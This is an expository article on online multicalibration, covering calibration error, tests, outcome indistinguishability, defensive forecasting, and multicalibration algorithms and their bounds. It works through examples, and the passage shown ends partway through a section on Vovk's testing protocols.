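# Online multicalibration when the tests change over time

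## Calibration, tests and the order in which they are chosen

Online multicalibration is a standard of accuracy for probability forecasts made one after another. A forecaster (a person, an algorithm or an AI system) gives a probability for each outcome before it occurs. The forecasts are multicalibrated if they are close to unbiased on every test in a stated class. A test selects some of the rounds, such as all Mondays or all patients over 60, and compares the forecasts on those rounds with what happened. Some algorithms meet this standard even when an adversary picks the outcomes. Their guarantee covers only the stated class, but people often think of a new test after the forecasting has begun. Whether the guarantee extends to such a test depends largely on when someone chose it and what they knew then.

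### The protocol and calibration

In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, the forecaster sees a context $x_t$, announces a forecast $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and then learns the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The context contains all the information the forecaster may use, such as pressure readings, a patient's file, the round number or the record of earlier rounds. The outcomes need not come from a probability distribution. They may be adaptive, meaning that an adversary chooses each one knowing the earlier rounds and the forecaster's method.

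Most papers let the forecaster randomize, which adds a step. In the protocol of Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, the forecaster first chooses a distribution over forecasts and then privately draws a forecast from it. The outcome may depend on the distribution but not on the draw. An adversary who saw the draw could set the outcome to 0 whenever the forecast was 0.5 or more and to 1 whenever it was lower. The forecaster would then be wrong by at least 0.5 each time, always in the same direction for a given forecast. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, credit David Oakes with proving that no deterministic strategy is calibrated against every sequence.

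Calibration itself is an older and simpler idea. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explained it with weather forecasts: of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, about 30 percent turn out rainy. The usual measure of failure is the calibration error,

$$\text{CalErr} = \sum_{v} \Big| \sum_{t:\, p_t = v} (p_t - y_t) \Big| .$$

To compute the calibration error, one groups the rounds by forecast value $v$, sums forecast minus outcome within each group, and adds the absolute values of these sums. The grouping prevents errors at different forecast values from cancelling. Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 for 1,000 rounds and a forecaster predicts 1, 0, 1, 0, wrong every time. The errors sum to zero over the whole record, but they sum to 500 in the rounds with forecast 1 and −500 in the rounds with forecast 0, so the calibration error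 is 1,000, the worst possible.

Even a forecaster who states the exact probabilities will usually have some error. If the forecast is 0.5 before each of 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the sum of forecast minus outcome has a standard deviation of about 16. In this literature, "small" therefore means small relative to the number of rounds $T$, so that the error per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

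### Tests and multicalibration error

With the same alternating outcomes, 0, 1, 0, 1 over 1,000 rounds, a forecaster who says 0.5 every time has only one pile. Its errors are 500 of +0.5 and 500 of −0.5, so the calibration error is zero. Foster and colleagues use this sequence to show how weak a requirement calibration is, and remark that such a weatherman should be fired. They also require calibration on the even rounds. The outcome on those rounds is always 1, so each of the 500 rounds contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the sum is −250. If the outcomes had been fair coin flips, the standard deviation of that sum would have been about 11.

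"Even rounds" is a test. In general a test is a function $g$ that gives each round a weight between 0 and 1, and the weight may depend on the context and on the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses the term "group function" for the same object, while Foster and colleagues write "checking rule". The bias on a test is the weighted sum of forecast minus outcome,

$$B(g) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, p_t)\,(p_t - y_t).$$

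The bias is positive when the forecasts were too high overall on the selected rounds and negative when they were too low. In the alternating example, the bias is −250 on "even rounds" and +250 on "odd rounds", so both biases have size 250.

For a class $G$ of tests, the multicalibration error applies the sorting by forecast value to each test and reports the worst result:

$$\text{MCerr}(G) = \max_{g \in G} \sum_{v} \Big| \sum_{t:\, p_t = v} g(x_t, p_t)\,(p_t - y_t) \Big| .$$

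If the only test in $G$ gives every round weight 1, this equals the calibration error. Huang and colleagues write outcome minus forecast inside the bars, which leaves the value unchanged.

Adding tests can reverse a ranking of forecasters. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) compares a constant forecast of 0.5 with a forecaster who predicts 0.1 before every 0 and 0.9 before every 1. Over 1,000 rounds in which 0s and 1s alternate, the second forecaster has a calibration error of 100, 50 at each value. The constant forecast has an error of 0, so it ranks higher on calibration alone even though it is uninformative. When tests for even rounds and odd rounds are added, the constant forecast's multicalibration error is 250, while the second forecaster's is still 100.

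Two extra tests still miss some simple patterns, however. Foster and Vohra also consider the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 1, repeated, for which the constant forecast 0.5 is unbiased on both the even and the odd rounds. It fails on the test "the last two outcomes were both 0", which over 1,000 rounds selects 250 rounds, all with outcome 1, for a bias of −125. Any finite class of tests may miss some fairly simple pattern.

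### Outcome indistinguishability

A second way to state the same kind of demand starts from simulation. A list of forecasts can be read as a recipe for producing outcomes: for each forecast, flip a coin that lands on 1 with that probability. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask that nobody in a stated class of observers be able to tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. Their illustration is a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patient files, with either the patients' actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's estimates, and it should respond to both in the same way. Formally, a predictor $\tilde p$ passes if every distinguisher $A$ in the class (a procedure that answers 1 or 0) satisfies

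$$\Big| \Pr\big[A(i, o_i^{*}; \tilde p) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(i, \tilde o_i; \tilde p) = 1\big] \Big| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $i$ is a randomly drawn individual, $o_i^{*}$ is the real outcome and $\tilde o_i$ is the coin flip. In other words, swapping real outcomes for simulated ones changes no distinguisher's rate of answering 1 by more than $\varepsilon$. Distinguishers can have more or less access to the predictor, from none at all up to its full code.

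That definition concerns individuals drawn from a fixed population. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give the online version, in which averages over rounds replace the probabilities:

$$\Big| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x_t, p_t, y_t) - \bar f_t \big) \Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $f$ plays the part of the distinguisher, and $\bar f_t$ is the value it would take on average in round $t$ if a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $p_t$ replaced the real outcome. The link with bias takes one line of algebra. Because an outcome is either 0 or 1, $f(x,p,y)$ equals $f(x,p,0)$ plus $y$ times the difference $f(x,p,1) - f(x,p,0)$. The first part is the same for real and simulated outcomes and cancels. What remains is the average of that difference multiplied by $y_t - p_t$, which, apart from its sign and the division by $T$, is the bias on a test whose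 weight is the difference. (The weight can be negative, in which case it is one ordinary test minus another.)

In the alternating example, let $f$ be 1 when the round is even and the outcome is 1. The real record contains 500 such rounds, while coin flips at 0.5 would produce 250 on average. The gap of 250 is the bias found earlier. Dividing it by the 1,000 rounds gives a distinguishing advantage of 0.25. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that if distinguishers may see the forecast for each sampled individual, outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration imply each other, for closely related classes and suitably adjusted error levels.

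Neither property guarantees that the forecasts are close to the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is then wrong by 0.5 for each person, but no efficient observer can distinguish it from reality.

Dawid's criterion dates from 1982. Around 2000, several papers extended it to many tests at once, including *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) and *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni, 2003). *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), usually dated to its publication in 2018, introduced the term multicalibration. The paper on outcome indistinguishability appeared in print in 2021.

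### Why the class has to be limited

In a guarantee "for every test in the class", someone first states the class, and the forecaster then adopts a method suited to it. Whatever the outcomes, the method produces a single list of forecasts with small bias on all the tests in the class simultaneously. The guarantee doesn't cover a test outside the class unless some combination of the tests inside reproduces it.

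If the class contains every possible test, a forecaster can pass them all only with forecasts that are nearly certain and nearly always right. One test in that class selects exactly the rounds on which the outcome was 1. The bias on it is the sum of $p_t - 1$ over those rounds, so every forecast below 1 makes the bias more negative. For 1,000 fair coin flips and forecasts of 0.5, the bias is about −250, although the forecaster gave the correct probability every time. A forecaster who always says 1 passes this test but fails the one that selects the rounds with outcome 0. Dawid excluded such tests in his original paper, and Foster and colleagues write that with completely arbitrary rules there is "no hope", since someone can tailor a rule to the sequence.

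Forbidding tests to read the outcome does not solve the problem. "Even rounds" reads only the round number, but so does "rounds 2, 3, 7, 11 and 12", and a person who has the record of outcomes can copy out the list of rounds that ended in 1. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists of rounds among 1,000, and one of them always matches. The class therefore needs a limit on its size or complexity as well. Foster and colleagues show that for a finite class some randomized strategy keeps the average bias on the worst test, with high probability, below a constant times

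$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of tests})}{T}} .$$

For a fixed number of tests, this bound shrinks as $T$ grows, and because it depends on the number of tests only through a logarithm, it can be small even for a very large class. For the class of all lists of rounds, the logarithm is proportional to $T$, so the bound never shrinks.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues faced the same difficulty with people instead of rounds. They wanted accurate predictions for every subgroup and observed that this would essentially require perfect predictions. In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts rain in two cities over ten winter days, giving a probability of 0.8 each day in city A and 0.2 each day in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster was too gloomy about A's sunny days, and the forecasts for those two days do exceed the outcomes by a total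 of 1.6. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand, and the paper concludes that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only afterwards.

The harder case in the same paper is an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, produces a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed potential it could have detected, or the group's members may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by considering only groups that a specified family of computations, such as small decision trees, can recognize from the individuals' data. The predictor must be calibrated on every such group, so the auditor's complaint has force if the group is one of these, even if the auditor names it late.

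### When a test can be fixed

The order matters to people who oversee AI systems because their tools improve. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn a language model's internal activations into readable text. Overseers may use a test built on this method to judge forecasts that a system issued before anyone could have written the test. For any round, there are four points at which someone can decide whether the round counts and how heavily.

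| When someone fixes the test | What that person can know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before forecasting starts | No forecasts or outcomes | "Even rounds", written down on day 0 |
| Before a given forecast | All earlier forecasts and outcomes | "Count tomorrow, because the forecasts ran low all week" |
| After the forecast, before the outcome | The earlier rounds and the current forecast | "Count today, because 0.9 looks too high" |
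| After the outcome | Everything about the round | "Count the days on which it rained" |

Standard theorems assume that the class of tests is fixed before forecasting starts. For example, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), which treats outcomes with more than two categories, fixes a known, finite family of groups at the start. Such a family can still include tests that depend on the forecast. The rule "rounds with a forecast above 0.8" can be written down before the first round, even though its weight on a given round is unknown until the forecast appears.

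Dawid allowed more freedom in choosing the test. The decision to include a day can wait until the day before, when the forecaster also makes the forecast, and it can use everything known by then. He proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of passing any such test in the long run. The theorem concerns the forecaster's beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee passing if those beliefs are wrong. A guarantee against an adversary needs a different argument. If the forecaster randomizes, the guarantee must also specify whether the person choosing the test sees the distribution or the forecast drawn from it.

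Some tests chosen after the outcome are hopeless, but choosing a test late does not by itself make it unfair. If "even rounds" was in the class from the start, an auditor who thinks of it on the last day still gets the full guarantee. The date matters when the test was added to the class later. Suppose someone adds "even rounds" after round 600 of the alternating sequence, when the forecaster has said 0.5 in every round so far. This is a late test, meaning one first written down after some of the forecasts it applies to. The forecaster can say 1 on every even round in the remaining 400 rounds. But the first 600 rounds have already contributed a bias of −150, and no later forecast can offset it, because the outcome on even rounds is always 1 and so forecast minus outcome is never positive.

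## How a forecaster passes a fixed set of tests whatever happens

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

Anyone who knows a deterministic forecaster's method and record can compute the next forecast, and can therefore always put the outcome on the other side of 0.5, like the earlier adversary who saw the random draw. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, attribute this construction to Dawid. Errors at the same forecast value never cancel, so

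$$\text{CalErr} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - y_t| \ge \frac{T}{2} .$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the calibration error is at least 500. Two tests, "forecasts below 0.5" and "forecasts of 0.5 or more", are enough to detect the failure. Their absolute biases sum to at least $T/2$, so at least one is $T/4$ or larger. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) dates Oakes's general theorem about deterministic methods to 1985.

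Dawid's construction works only if the adversary knows on which side of 0.5 the forecast will fall, and a forecaster can hide this by randomizing. Suppose the rounds with forecast 0.49 have a total bias of −10 and the rounds with forecast 0.51 have a total bias of +10. If the forecaster predictably announces either number, the adversary can pick the outcome that adds 0.51 to the calibration error. Suppose the forecaster instead flips a fair coin to choose between the two numbers. An outcome of 1 then either worsens the bias at 0.49 by 0.51 or improves the bias at 0.51 by 0.49. An outcome of 0 either improves the bias at 0.49 by 0.49 or worsens the bias at 0.51 by 0.51. Whichever outcome the adversary picks, the calibration error grows by only 0.01 on average, which is half the gap between the two forecasts.

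Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that some randomized method keeps the expected calibration error small relative to $T$ for every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier rounds.

The construction also depends on a test that changes abruptly at 0.5. Vovk and colleagues showed that a deterministic forecaster can pass the tests if each test's weight changes continuously with the forecast. Against Dawid's adversary, their forecasts converge to 0.5, and a continuous test gives almost the same weight to forecasts just below and just above 0.5.

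### Defensive forecasting with one test

The method of Vovk and colleagues is called defensive forecasting. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that neither outcome can add to the errors already on record. Perdomo and Recht teach it with a single test that counts every round equally. Let $B$ be the running bias, the sum of forecast minus outcome over the earlier rounds. After a new round with forecast $p$ and outcome $y$, its square is

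$$(B + p - y)^2 = B^2 + 2B\,(p - y) + (p - y)^2 .$$

The forecaster can always keep the middle term from being positive. If $B$ is positive, so that past forecasts were too high overall, the forecaster says 0, which makes $p - y$ either 0 or −1 and the middle term at most zero. If $B$ is negative, the forecaster says 1, and the middle term is again at most zero. If $B$ is zero, the middle term is zero whatever the forecast. So each round $B^2$ grows by at most $(p-y)^2$, which is at most 1. After $T$ rounds $B^2$ is at most $T$, and the bias is at most $\sqrt{T}$ in size.

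Perdomo and Recht work out what this rule does in practice. If the forecaster starts with 0 and says 0 whenever $B$ is zero, each later forecast repeats the previous outcome. The total bias is then always 0 or −1, much closer to zero than $\sqrt{T}$. But if the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 for 1,000 rounds, the forecaster is right in the first round and wrong in the other 999.

### Several tests at once

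With tests $g_1, \dots, g_k$ the forecaster keeps a running bias $B_j$ for each one. In a round with context $x$, the forecaster combines these biases, weighting each by how much its test would count the round:

$$S(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j(x, p)\, B_j .$$

The aim is now to limit the sum of the squared biases. In one round that sum changes by

$$2\,(p - y)\,S(p) + (p-y)^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j(x,p)^2 .$$

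The cross term is $2(p-y)S(p)$. To keep it from being positive whichever outcome follows, the forecaster searches as follows:

- If $S(1) \le 0$, forecast 1.
- Otherwise, if $S(0) \ge 0$, forecast 0.
- Otherwise $S$ is negative at 0 and positive at 1. Because it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between. Forecast that value.

Perdomo and Recht use outcome minus forecast, which reverses the inequalities. A binary search finds the root, and each step takes time proportional to the number of tests. Since every weight is at most 1, the sum of squared biases after $T$ rounds is at most $kT$, so no single bias exceeds $\sqrt{kT}$.

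The following example runs the forecaster by hand against Dawid's adversary, using two tests. The "low" test gives each round the weight $1 - p$, and the "high" test gives it the weight $p$. Then $S(0)$ is the running bias on "low", $S(1)$ is the running bias on "high", and $S$ is a straight line between them. Any forecast is allowed in the first round, and the forecaster starts with 0.5.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Bias on "low" afterwards | Bias on "high" afterwards | Sum of squares |
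|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.81 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1 | −0.91 | 0.57 | 1.157 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 1.356 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 1 | −1.02 | 0.71 | 1.532 |

Before round 2 both biases are positive, so the forecaster predicts 0. Before round 3 the line runs from −0.75 to 0.25 and crosses zero at 0.75, so the forecaster predicts 0.75. From then on the forecaster always predicts a value where the line is zero. The squared weights of the two tests add up to at most 1 in each round, so after six rounds the sum of the squared biases can be at most 6. Here it is 1.53.

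The forecaster is still badly calibrated. All six forecasts are different, so no errors cancel, and the calibration error is 4.04 out of a possible 6. The deterministic forecaster keeps the bias small on the two smooth tests but not on the sharp ones that calibration requires.

Vovk and colleagues originally presented the method as a betting game. A skeptic bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply, and gains $s\,(y - p)$ from a stake $s$. If the skeptic's stake depends continuously on the forecast, the forecaster can use the same three-case search to keep the skeptic's capital from ever growing.

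In a simulation with 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a version of the method gave forecasts almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which is essentially the running average of past outcomes. The forecasts dropped fairly quickly during the 1,000 zeros that followed, then started to rise during the next 1,000 ones but lingered around 0.5 on the way up.

### From smooth tests to exact forecast values

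Calibration requires small bias at each exact forecast value, but "the forecast was exactly 0.90" is not a continuous test. Perdomo and Recht solve this by rounding at random. The forecaster computes a forecast by the method above, then announces one of the two nearest grid points. With grid points 0.05 apart, a computed forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so its average is still 0.89.

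The chance of announcing 0.90 rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the computed forecast goes from 0.85 to 0.90, then falls back to 0 by 0.95. Averaged over the random rounding, selecting the rounds announced as 0.90 is therefore a continuous test of the computed forecast, and defensive forecasting keeps the bias on such tests small. The adversary may know that the computed forecast is 0.89, as long as it doesn't learn which way the forecast was rounded until the outcome is fixed.

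### How fine the grid should be

A coarse grid causes large rounding errors, while a fine grid leaves few rounds at each value to average out chance. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* explains the best compromise with an argument that goes back to Sergiu Hart. The argument first reverses the order of play. If the adversary had to commit first to a rule for setting the probability of each outcome, and the forecaster knew that rule, the forecaster could state the true probability every time, rounded to the nearest of about $m$ grid values.

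Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/m$, which costs at most $T/m$ in total. Chance adds a second cost. If the forecaster uses a value $k$ times, the outcomes on those rounds differ from their expected total by roughly $\sqrt{k}$. This cost is greatest when the forecaster uses all $m$ values equally often, $T/m$ times each, and it then totals about

$$m\sqrt{T/m} = \sqrt{mT} .$$

For a million rounds the two costs, leaving out constant factors, are:

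| Grid values $m$ | Rounding, $T/m$ | Noise, $\sqrt{mT}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 |

The two error terms are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, and each is then $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, each is 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per round.

In the real game, the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's rule. But by the minimax theorem, a player who can randomize in a suitable zero-sum game (where one side's gain is the other's loss) can guarantee as good a result moving first as moving second. So some randomized forecasting method achieves the $T^{2/3}$ bound without knowing the rule. The argument also extends to many tests, because honest rounded forecasts have small bias on any set of rounds, as long as each round is selected before its outcome is known. However, the argument proves only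 that a method exists and gives no practical way to compute the forecasts.

### The standard multicalibration algorithm

Defensive forecasting gives explicit forecasts, but its bias bound of $\sqrt{kT}$ is weak when there are many tests. With a million tests and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 316,000, more than the number of rounds. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by replacing the squares with exponentials, which grow so fast that the largest bias dominates the sum.

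Their forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ buckets, such as ten of width 0.1, and tracks the bias $B_{g,i}$ of each test $g$ on the rounds with forecasts in bucket $i$. Each pair of test and bucket has a positive copy with value $e^{\eta B_{g,i}}$ and a negative copy with value $e^{-\eta B_{g,i}}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. The positive copy becomes large when the forecasts are too high, and the negative copy when they are too low. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) also pairs a penalty for overestimates with one for underestimates, and recovers a wide range of multicalibration algorithms as strategies in the resulting game.

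The forecaster tries to keep the total of all copies, $L$, small. When a context $x$ arrives, the forecaster computes for each bucket

$$C_i = \sum_{g \text{ selects } x} \left( e^{\eta B_{g,i}} - e^{-\eta B_{g,i}} \right),$$

which is positive if forecasts in that bucket have tended to be too high on the tests that count this round. If every $C_i$ is negative, the forecaster says 1. If every $C_i$ is positive, the forecaster says 0. In the remaining cases there are two neighbouring buckets whose values of $C_i$ have opposite signs, or one of which is zero. The forecaster then randomizes between two almost equal numbers on either side of their common boundary, with probabilities that make the two values average to zero.

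For example, suppose $C_i$ is −3 for forecasts from 0.6 up to 0.7 and +1 for forecasts from 0.7 up to 0.8. The forecaster says a number just under 0.7 with probability 1/4 and exactly 0.7 with probability 3/4, so that $C_i$ averages $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac34(1) = 0$. The error is practically the same for both numbers, about −0.3 if the outcome is 1 and about 0.7 if it is 0. Because this error is multiplied by $C_i$, which averages zero, neither outcome changes $L$ in expectation, apart from a small second-order term. This mixture solves the small zero-sum game in which the forecaster tries to keep $L$ low and the adversary tries to raise it.

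The error bound follows from adding up the second-order terms. With $k$ tests, $L$ starts at $2kn$, because every copy starts at 1. In each round its expected value grows by a factor of at most about $1 + 2\eta^2$, so after $T$ rounds it is at most about $2kn\,e^{2\eta^2 T}$. No bias can exceed $\ln(L)/\eta$. The expected size of the largest bias is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\ln(2kn)}{\eta} + 2\eta T .$$

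A larger $\eta$ reduces the first term but increases the second. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{\ln(2kn)/(2T)}$, which gives

$$2\sqrt{2T\ln(2kn)} .$$

### A million tests

With ten buckets and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,550 for one test and about 3,670 for a million tests. The permitted bias grows by a factor of only 2.4 because the number of tests appears under a logarithm and a square root. With a million tests, the forecaster needs about 5.6 times as many rounds to reach the same error per round as with one test.

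The computing time grows much faster. In every round, the forecaster has to add up the copies of every test that selects the current context, which in the worst case is a million tests. Gupta and colleagues note that this takes far less time if each context belongs to few groups and the forecaster can list those groups quickly.

Their bound is also the same for every test, however few rounds it selects. For a test that selects only 2,000 of the 100,000 rounds, a limit of 3,670 is no constraint at all, since its bias could never exceed 2,000. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, prove a bound that adapts to the size of the test. They also keep a positive and a negative copy of each test, but they update the weights with an algorithm whose error for each copy depends on that copy's own record. For a family of $N$ tests with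 weights 0 or 1, their expected bias on a test is at most a constant times

$$\ln(2NT) + \sqrt{\ln(2NT)\; n_g} ,$$

where $n_g$ is the expected number of rounds the test selects. With a million tests and 100,000 rounds, this expression is about 254 for a test that selects 2,000 rounds, so the bound can be informative even for fairly small groups.

These bounds apply to one test at one range of forecasts, while the multicalibration error adds up the biases over all forecast values. To bound the sum, one can treat each pair of test and grid value as a test of its own. For a single original test, the $m$ grid values share at most $T$ rounds, so their square-root terms add up to at most about $\sqrt{mT}$ times the square root of the logarithm. Rounding adds at most $T/m$, as before. With $m = T^{1/3}$, the multicalibration error is at most about

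$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(\text{number of tests})},$$

apart from further logarithmic factors in $T$. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* credits this rate to Noarov and colleagues, and proves that in general no method can improve on $T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

### What the forecaster has guaranteed

The guarantee holds against any adversary who cannot see the forecaster's current random draw. The bounds above hold on average over these draws, but Gupta and colleagues also prove a bound, with a somewhat larger constant, that holds with high probability for a single run.

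Small bias on well-chosen tests is useful to people who act on the forecasts. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 0.3. If the class contains the tests "forecast above 0.3" and "forecast of 0.3 or less", the forecasts are nearly unbiased both on the days this person carries an umbrella and on the days they don't. Noarov and colleagues show that this person could not have done much better by always carrying an umbrella, never carrying one, or doing the opposite every day.

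Forecasts can have small bias and still be inaccurate, as the constant forecast of 0.5 showed, and the forecaster may know nothing about the outcomes. Perdomo and Recht describe defensive forecasting as bookkeeping because the forecaster corrects past errors and needs no theory of what will happen next.

Some relative accuracy is possible if the right tests are in the class. Let $h_t$ be the forecasts of a rival, available before each round. Expanding the square of $h_t - y_t = (h_t - p_t) + (p_t - y_t)$ and summing over rounds gives

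$$\sum_t (p_t - y_t)^2 \;\le\; \sum_t (h_t - y_t)^2 + 2\,|B(h)| + 2\,|B(p)| ,$$

where $B(h)$ is the bias on the test that weights each round by the rival's forecast and $B(p)$ the bias on the test that weights it by the forecaster's own. If both biases are small, the forecaster's total squared error is at most slightly larger than the rival's. Perdomo and Recht prove a result of this kind for all linear formulas of bounded size at once, so the forecaster does nearly as well as the best such formula chosen in hindsight. If every formula in that family predicts badly, the forecaster may predict just as badly and still have small bias on every test.

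## Reacting outcomes and reacting tests

The algorithms described so far handle adaptive outcomes, but their test class is fixed before the first round. Tests can also be adaptive, meaning that someone chooses each round's weight after seeing the earlier forecasts and outcomes, and perhaps the current forecast. A forecaster can handle a new test in every round, provided the test comes before the forecast.

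### What an outcome may react to

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes opponents ranging from an "oblivious" sequence, which does not depend on the forecasts, to a fully adaptive adversary. In the protocol of Huang and colleagues, even a fully adaptive adversary sees only the past, the context and the forecaster's distribution, not the forecast drawn from it. Foster and Hart compare this limit to a game such as matching pennies, where the best strategy is to flip a coin, but an opponent who sees how the coin landed can beat it.

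Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts "leaky" if the adversary sees them before choosing the outcome. Deterministic forecasts always leak, so they cannot be calibrated against every adversary, but they can still pass tests whose weight changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent. The forecaster is far off at each exact value, but a test that changes gradually treats the two values almost alike, and both are close to the overall rate of rain, which is 90 of 300 days, or 30 percent. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can pass all such tests using only a fixed number of recent rounds. Alternating between 50.01 and 49.99 percent is enough to pass them against Dawid's adversary. Perdomo and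 Recht likewise allow the outcomes in defensive forecasting to depend on the forecast.

A leaked forecast may also change the outcome when no one is trying to make the forecaster fail. Suppose the outcome is the share of commuters who drive, and forecasts of heavy traffic keep some of them at home, so that a forecast $p$ leads to a share of $0.9 - 0.5p$. Whenever the forecast is close to some value $c$, the average outcome is close to $0.9 - 0.5c$. Forecasts that pass the smooth tests must therefore satisfy $c \approx 0.9 - 0.5c$ in most rounds, which puts them near 0.6. Foster and Hart point out that, for any continuous reaction, a method that passes smooth tests despite leaks has to find a forecast that roughly comes true once people have heard it.

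### Vovk's two protocols

Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* studies tests that react using a betting game in which a tester with stake $s$ gains $s\,(y - p)$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. Every bet on a 0/1 outcome that is fair at the forecast odds has this form. A positive stake is a bet that the forecast is too low. Over many rounds, the tester's total gain is minus the bias on a test whose weights are the stakes.

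Vovk defines two protocols, which differ in whether the tester or the forecaster moves first.

| Step | Testing protocol | Defensive forecasting protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context appears | The context appears |
| 2 | The forecaster announces $p$ | The tester announces a rule $s(\cdot)$ that gives a stake for every possible forecast |
| 3 | The tester, who has seen $p$, announces a stake $s$ | The forecaster, who has seen the rule, announces $p$ |
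| 4 | The outcome $y$ appears | The outcome $y$ appears |
| 5 | The tester gains $s\,(y-p)$ | The tester gains $s(p)\,(y-p)$ |

The testing protocol is suited to judging forecasts. Suppose the tester starts with capital 1 and never risks going below zero. If each outcome occurs with the forecast probability, given everything the tester knew when betting, then the chance that the capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$. A tester who multiplies the starting capital by 20 therefore has good evidence against the forecasts, since the chance of this would be at most 5 percent if the forecast probabilities were correct.

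But no forecaster can be sure of surviving this protocol if the outcomes react to the stakes. Let the tester flip a coin after each forecast and stake +1 on heads and −1 on tails. An adversary who sees the stake sets the outcome to 1 after heads and to 0 after tails. The tester gains $1 - p$ on heads and $p$ on tails, so the average gain is

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\,p = \tfrac12$$

whatever the forecast was. Over 1,000 rounds the tester wins about 500. Randomizing doesn't help the forecaster, because the forecast comes before the coin flip. In the defensive forecasting protocol the same tester wins nothing. The forecaster sees the stake, says 1 if it is +1 and 0 if it is −1, and is right every time.

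### Takemura's lemma

In the defensive forecasting protocol, the forecaster can keep the tester's capital from rising whatever outcomes follow, provided each rule the tester announces is continuous in a sense explained below. Vovk credits this result to Akimichi Takemura, who obtained a version of it in 2004, and derives it from an older lemma by Leonid Levin.

For 0/1 outcomes, the proof applies the three-case search from defensive forecasting to the stake $s$. The forecaster predicts 1 if $s(1) \ge 0$, 0 if $s(0) \le 0$, and otherwise a value at which the stake is zero. The tester uses a new rule in each of the following four rounds.

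| Round | Stake rule | Forecast | Gain if the outcome is 0 | Gain if the outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 - 2p$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.2 - p$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 at every forecast | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 at every forecast | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The forecaster uses only the current rule, so the tester can reveal the strategy one round at a time or make it up along the way. Vovk and colleagues proved the 0/1 case in the same form, with the tester announcing a new function in every round.

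With more than two possible outcomes, a forecast is a probability distribution $P$ over the outcomes, and a search along a line no longer works. Vovk's proof uses a minimax theorem instead. Let $\phi(Q, P)$ be the tester's average gain when the forecast is $P$ and the outcome comes from a distribution $Q$. If the forecast is correct, so that $Q = P$, the average gain is at most zero, because the rules of the protocol allow no bet that favours the tester at the stated odds. Ky Fan's minimax theorem then provides a single forecast $P^*$ with

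$$\phi(Q, P^*) \le \sup_P \phi(P, P) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } Q .$$

The distribution $Q$ may put all its probability on one outcome. So the tester gains nothing from any outcome when the forecast is $P^*$, even if an adversary picks the outcome after hearing the forecast.

### One rule under three timings

Continuity matters because a discontinuous rule can jump from a positive stake to a negative one without passing through zero. For example, a tester might stake +1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and −1 otherwise.

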